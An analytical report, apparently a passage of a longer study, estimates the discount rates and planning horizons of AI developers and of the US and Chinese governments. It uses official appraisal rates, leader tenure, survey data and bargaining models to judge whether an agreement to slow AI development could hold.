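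According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company explains this in its filing by warning investors that it will fall behind its rivals if the plan fails. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The filing could show what managers plan to do, or only what they think investors want to hear.

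Altman's and Musk's support for a slowdown is weak evidence of patience, because they gave up little by agreeing in public and neither committed his company to slowing down alone. A year of restraint is weak evidence for the same reason if nobody was tempted to break it.

The timing of a change could make it more informative. If a company dropped a promise to pause just after a rival released a much stronger model, fear of losing would be a natural explanation. If it dropped the promise when its financing tightened and its rivals' behaviour stayed the same, impatience would be more likely. An observer would need to see many such changes to tell the two explanations apart reliably.

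### A range of plausible rates

The evidence supports only broad ranges. Those in the next table are judgements based on the studies and contracts above, and are not adjusted for inflation. They exclude the risk of catastrophe, which most race models include separately.

| Part of the rate | AI unit of a large company (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) | Independent developer (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
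| Cost of capital | 8–10% | 10–15% |
| Premium added by managers | 0–5 points | 0–5 points |
| Failure or loss of control, if not already included | 0–1 point | 0–5 points |
| Effective discount rate | 8–16% | 10–25% |
| Planning horizon | 6–12 years | 4–10 years |

The cost of capital in the middle column starts near the average that large companies report. In the right-hand column, it starts above what Anthropic paid on its junior debt, because shareholders bear more risk than lenders. Anthropic's successful share sale may since have moved its cost of capital closer to that of the large companies. Its managers might still take years to change their hurdle rates if they behave like those in Gormsen and Huber's data. There is too little evidence on OpenAI to distinguish its cost of capital from Anthropic's.

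At the extremes, one company's rate could be three times another's, a gap of 17 percentage points. The midpoints of the two ranges, 12 and 17.5 percent, are only 5.5 percentage points apart. Because the ranges overlap, an independent developer could be more patient than a large company.

All these rates are well above the 3 percent a year in Gan's model. If the time unit in the two-rate example is ten years, they are also far below the 65 percent at which a firm would break away from joint pacing. All these companies would then be patient enough, in that example, to keep a visible slowdown going.

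The differences could still matter when cheating is hard to detect. In the late-detection example with a 6 percent annual hazard, a company with a 12 percent discount rate would keep the agreement if new capabilities stayed hidden for up to 36 months, compared with 21 months at 17.5 percent. If these two companies bargained over the terms, the more patient one would get 59 percent of the gains from an agreement, according to Rubinstein's formula with frequent offers.

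## Estimating the planning horizons of governments

A government has more than one discount rate. Officials use one to appraise public projects, the leader may look no further than the end of a term, and citizens have their own degree of patience. People often confuse the three, although they can lead to opposite conclusions. In an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, the leaders' horizons would probably matter most, but the rates for public projects are the easiest to look up.

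### Official rates for public projects

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets discount rates for appraising federal programmes. From November 2023 the main rate was 3.1 percent above inflation. OMB's *Appendix D* (2023) starts from the average real return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7 percent, and adds 0.3 points to match a different measure of inflation. It then adds 1.1 points for risk, because the benefits of public projects tend to shrink when the economy does badly.

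That rate lasted 17 months, until OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the new rules in April 2025 and restored the 1992 rules, which set the rate at 7 percent. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) bases this figure on the pretax return on private investment because public projects partly displace such investment.

The US government also uses other discount rates. For leases and for comparing the costs of equivalent programmes, OMB (2026) lists real government borrowing rates of 1.1 to 2.0 percent. Water project planners used 3.25 percent in the year to September 2026, according to PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). The White House office that reviews regulations uses 7 percent when accounting for the costs of rules, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains.

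The United Kingdom bases its discount rate on people's preferences over time instead of investment returns. Its old rate of 3.5 percent was the sum of 0.5 points for pure time preference, 2 for expected growth in consumption and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. Growth matters because an extra pound is worth less to people who will be richer. According to HM Treasury, the rate fell to 3 percent for benefits more than 30 years away and 2.5 percent after 75 years.

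In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a discount rate of 3 percent for the first 30 years. They kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent, and multiplied growth by 1.25 to reflect how quickly extra money loses value as people grow richer. Adding these two terms and subtracting 0.5 for the possibility of economic disasters gave 1.875 percent. They rounded this to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice, then added 1 percentage point for project risk. University of York (2026) reported that the government adopted the headline rate of 3 percent but accepted only 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full. In October 2026, the government changed the discounting rules in *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's guide to appraisal.

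China's main handbook for appraising construction projects is *The Economic Assessment Method and Parameters for Capital Construction Project* (2006), from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency. It sets a social discount rate of 8 percent and allows lower rates for projects whose benefits take a long time to arrive. The handbook is not binding, but officials use it when deciding which projects to approve, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2007), who helped write it. *建设项目经济评价参数研究*, a Chinese study of such parameters, reports that many Chinese economists base the rate on what capital could earn elsewhere, which is also the basis for the American 7 percent rate.

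| Official rate | Real rate per year | Value today of 100 in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 to April 2025 | 3.1% | 54 |
| United States, since April 2025 | 7% | 26 |
| United Kingdom, until 2026 | 3.5% | 50 |
| United Kingdom, new rate | 3% | 55 |
| China, 2006 handbook | 8% | 21 |

China also uses a lower rate for evaluating drugs. *Determining a Discount Rate for Pharmacoeconomic Evaluations in China* notes that the 2020 guidelines recommend 5 percent and estimates that 4.46 percent would suit the years 2026 to 2040. Pure time preference accounts for only 2 percentage points of that estimate. Nearly all the rest comes from expected consumption growth of 3.45 percent a year, multiplied by 0.75.

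### Why project rates are a poor guide to a security contest

A fast-growing country can have a high project rate without being impatient. For example, two governments might both have a pure time preference of 0.5 percent and apply the old British formula without its catastrophe term. If one expects growth of 2 percent and the other 6 percent, their project rates are 2.5 and 6.5 percent. Rates based on investment returns have the same problem, because returns are often high where capital is scarce.

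The discount rate set by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) more than doubled in a day in 2025 because OMB had changed its view of what a discount rate should measure. It is unlikely that the country's patience fell by half at the same time.

Military decisions also largely bypass these calculations. The 1992 circular gives the choice between alternative defence systems as a typical case for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which officials look for the cheapest way to provide a benefit without putting a dollar value on it. They discount the costs at the government's borrowing rate, usually after someone has decided that the country needs the system. A president deciding whether to race for advanced AI would be making that earlier kind of decision, for which there is no official discount rate.

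The discount rates governments use to evaluate projects could affect spending on AI safety. Suppose a federal programme costs $1 billion now and would prevent $3 billion of damage in 20 years. At a discount rate of 3.1 percent, the benefit is worth $1.63 billion today, so the programme passes. At 7 percent, the benefit is worth $0.78 billion, so it fails. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5 percent for British projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that provide the most benefit in a disaster. Some protection against AI accidents might qualify for that rate.

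A modeller who used the old British discount rate in a race model with its own disaster risk would need to remove any AI risk from the rate's catastrophe term to avoid counting that risk twice.

### Turning a leader's tenure into a discount rate

If leaders care only about their time in office, their effective discount rate includes the hazard rate of losing office. Dividing the number of leaders who left office by the number of years observed gives a rough estimate of this hazard rate. The next table uses this estimate for the period from 1945 (1949 for China) through 2025 and adds an assumed pure time preference of 2 percent.

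| | Leaders who left office | Hazard rate per year | Effective discount rate | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18 | 22% | 24% | 4 years |
| United States | 14 | 17% | 19% | 5 years |
| China | 5 | 7% | 9% | 12 years |

The Chinese figure is based on who held the most power, so it includes Deng Xiaoping, who was never formally the party's leader. Counting official party leaders instead gives six departures and a hazard rate of 8 percent.

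Five departures is a small sample, however. If departures occurred randomly at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annual rate would be 2 to 15 percent for China and 10 to 29 percent for the United States. Because these ranges overlap, tenure is evidence of a longer horizon for Chinese leaders but not proof. The average for China also depends heavily on Mao Zedong, who ruled for 27 years.

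### Elections, term limits and succession

A constant hazard rate of losing office describes American presidents poorly, because they rarely leave between elections and cannot win more than two. Of the 12 sitting presidents who stood in a general election between 1948 and 2020, eight won. Suppose a president values each year in office at 1, has a pure time preference of 2 percent a year and expects the same two-in-three chance of a second term. The president's expected remaining time in office is then worth 6.2 on the first day of the first term and 2.0 halfway through the second.

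The same person's planning horizon can vary greatly over time. At the end of 2026, Donald Trump has a little over two years left in office, and a benefit that arrives in 2030 would count for nothing if he cared only about his time in office. A president in a first term might value a benefit just before the next election highly and one just after it much less. It is hard to persuade either to accept an agreement whose drawbacks come early and benefits come later.

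The end of a career can free a leader from short-term pressure. A president who will never face voters again can adopt an unpopular policy now to improve their reputation later. Besley and Case found in 1995 that American governors who could not run again let taxes and spending rise more than those who could. This shows that term limits change behaviour, but it does not show that governors became less patient, since having less reason to please voters could also explain the change.

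China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, so Xi Jinping has no fixed date for leaving office. He is 73, an age at which about 3 percent of men in the general population die each year. He also has no publicly designated successor. A leader in that position may expect to stay in office for a decade but has little assurance that anyone will continue his policies afterwards. Naming a successor would give him more assurance but might also create a rival.

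Insecurity matters more when losing office is dangerous. A defeated American president can usually retire in comfort. An autocrat who loses power may face prison or death, so he has more reason to value whatever keeps him in power this year. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a secure autocrat has a stake in the country's future income, while an insecure one gains by taking what he can now. Blaydes applied a similar idea to oil producers, using political instability as a sign of impatience.

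### Caring about the party or the country

Few leaders care only about their time in office. Suppose a leader gives payoffs that arrive after leaving office a fixed share of the weight they would have had before. Using the hazard rates above, 100 arriving in ten years is then worth the following today:

| Weight on payoffs after leaving office | American leader | Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42 |
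| Half | 48 | 62 |
| Full | 82 | 82 |

If neither leader cares what happens after leaving office, the Chinese leader values the payoff three times as highly as the rival leader does. If both give later outcomes half the weight of those during their tenure, the difference is less than a third, and at full weight it disappears. A modest amount of patriotism or concern for reputation therefore matters more than the exact hazard rate.

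Loyalty to a party extends a leader's horizon much further in China than in the United States. Control of the White House passed from one party to the other 11 times between 1945 and 2025, a hazard rate of about 14 percent a year. With the same 2 percent time preference, an American leader who cared equally about every year of party rule would have a horizon of only six years, compared with five for one who cared only about office.

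The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949. Its hazard rate could still be above zero, but a rate above 4 percent a year would make 76 years without a loss of power unlikely. At 4 percent, a leader who cared about the party's whole future would have a horizon of 17 years, and a lower rate would make it longer. The party's record is better evidence of long Chinese horizons than the tenure of individual leaders, provided that leaders treat the party's interests as their own. Mao's purges of his colleagues during the Cultural Revolution show that a leader's interests can differ greatly from the party's.

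### How patient citizens are

The Global Preferences Survey offers the best comparison of ordinary people's patience. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes its results for 80,000 people in 76 countries. In 2012, the polling company Gallup surveyed a representative sample of each country's population, usually about 1,000 people.

Participants first made five hypothetical choices between money now and a larger sum in a year. In the German version, the first choice was between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months. The offer for waiting then rose if the person took the 100 euros and fell if they chose to wait, so each answer narrowed the possible range of their discount rate. Interviewers told people to assume no inflation, and the amounts in each country depended on its median income. Participants also rated their willingness to give something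 up today to benefit more later. The final score combines both, with more weight on the choices.

The survey's patience scale has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all participants. Americans score about 0.8, among the highest averages in the survey, and Chinese participants about 0.4. This difference is small compared with the differences among people in the same country. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, a randomly chosen American would be more patient than a randomly chosen Chinese person about 61 percent of the time.

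People can also behave less patiently with real money. In the 1990s, the American military offered more than 65,000 departing members a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, found that most took the lump sum, even though choosing the yearly payments was equivalent to earning over 17 percent a year. Some may have had urgent bills or doubted that the government would keep paying, and people leaving the military are not typical Americans. Still, people who score high for patience on a survey can have a high discount rate.

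Citizens' patience affects policy only as far as leaders respond to it. It should therefore matter more in the United States than in China, but American voters judge a president on many things besides AI. The survey also asked people about their own money, and someone who saves for retirement may still want the government to beat a rival this year.

### Does China plan further ahead than the United States?

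The usual case for long Chinese horizons starts with the government's official plans. China has issued five-year plans since the 1950s, and its leaders have set goals for 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Its 2017 national AI plan included targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. American policy changes more often because of elections. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI lasted 15 months before Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. These differences and the Communist Party's long hold on power make it plausible that Chinese leaders expect to benefit from decisions that American leaders would leave to a successor.

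But a distant target is easy to announce, and much of Chinese planning is short-term. NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), presented to the national legislature in March, reviews one annual plan and proposes the next. Local officials often change posts after three or four years, so they can gain from quick growth and leave the debts to their successors. The government also kept strict limits on births for more than two decades after fertility fell below replacement level. Meanwhile, the United States has maintained alliances and research agencies for generations despite its elections.

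One popular story about Chinese patience is probably based on a misunderstanding. In 1972 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai supposedly said it was too early to judge the French Revolution. Richard Nixon's interpreter, Chas Freeman, later explained that Zhou meant the French protests of 1968.

Research on great powers gives a further reason not to treat patience as a national trait. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein asks why established powers often help a rising state that may later threaten them. He argues that the rising state can help with their immediate problems, while its future intentions are uncertain. The rising state gains by avoiding conflict until it is stronger. Rivalry grows when the established power starts to focus on the long-term threat or the rising state is no longer willing to wait. Edelstein applies this argument to cases including the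 rise of Germany before 1914 and the start of the Cold War, and then to China.

On this account, a longer American horizon could worsen relations, because the United States would give more weight to what China might do with its power later. A patient China would avoid confrontation as long as it expected its position to improve. But if its leaders came to believe that an American breakthrough in AI would permanently fix the balance of power, waiting would no longer help them, and their patience would become a reason to race. Edelstein's cases support the idea that horizons depend on circumstances, but historians can usually infer leaders' horizons only from what they said and did, which may have other explanations.

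The claim that China plans further ahead is therefore plausible for the top leadership, unproven for the state as a whole and contrary to the survey evidence for citizens. If the leaders' effective discount rates were 9 percent in China and 19 percent in the United States, China would get about 69 percent of the gains from an agreement under Rubinstein's bargaining formula with frequent offers. The American leader's higher rate would also determine how late inspectors could discover a violation without undermining the agreement. In the late-detection example with a 6 percent annual hazard, a leader with a 19 percent rate would keep the agreement if new capabilities stayed hidden for up to 18 months. At 50 percent, roughly the rate of a leader with two years left, the limit is six months.

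### What the two governments did about AI in 2026

Neither government's actions in 2026 clearly show how patient it is. The White House Accord does not limit the speed of AI development, so it required little sacrifice from a president who wanted American firms to stay ahead. In August, China Information News (2026), an official statistics newspaper, described continued efforts to spread AI through manufacturing and build centres for humanoid robots under the "AI Plus" programme. The Chinese government had set targets for the programme for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Both governments were encouraging the use or development of AI, which a patient government might do to gain a lasting lead and an impatient one might do for quick growth.

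American chip exports show how a government's choice, like a company's, can fit different combinations of patience and beliefs about the future. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. These chips were more powerful than those Nvidia had previously been allowed to export there, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules accordingly in January 2026. The policy looks impatient because it raises money now and helps a rival later. Supporters, however, argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a long-term aim.

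### Measurements that would narrow the range

Better estimates would come from choices between early and late benefits that have no effect on the race, such as decisions about road maintenance. Suppose a government can spend 100 now to avoid a repair costing 200 in five years. If it knows this, has the money and still declines, its annual discount rate must be above 14 percent. Comparing many such projects with the same cost today but savings at different dates would help separate impatience from a dislike of spending on roads.

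The choice between leasing and buying government buildings could provide similar evidence. An agency that repeatedly leases buildings when buying would cost less over 20 years is giving up later savings for a lower bill now. Researchers would need to allow for budget rules, which can force even a patient official to lease because the full purchase price counts against one year's budget.

To isolate the effect of tenure, researchers could compare the same government's choices before and after a change in how long its leader expected to stay, such as China's removal of presidential term limits in 2018 or an American president's re-election to a final term. If expected time in office is the main influence on planning horizons, spending on projects with distant benefits should rise after the removal of term limits and fall after the re-election, relative to spending on projects that produce benefits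 quickly. Since each event also changed much else, comparisons across many governors or provincial leaders would be more reliable than two national cases.

Researchers could ask officials the questions Gallup asked the public, but about public benefits instead of personal income. For instance, they could ask an official to choose between saving 100 lives from floods next year and 150 in ten years. Someone indifferent between the two discounts those lives at about 4.5 percent a year. Asking the same officials about benefits before and after the next election or party congress would show how much of their impatience comes from the political calendar.
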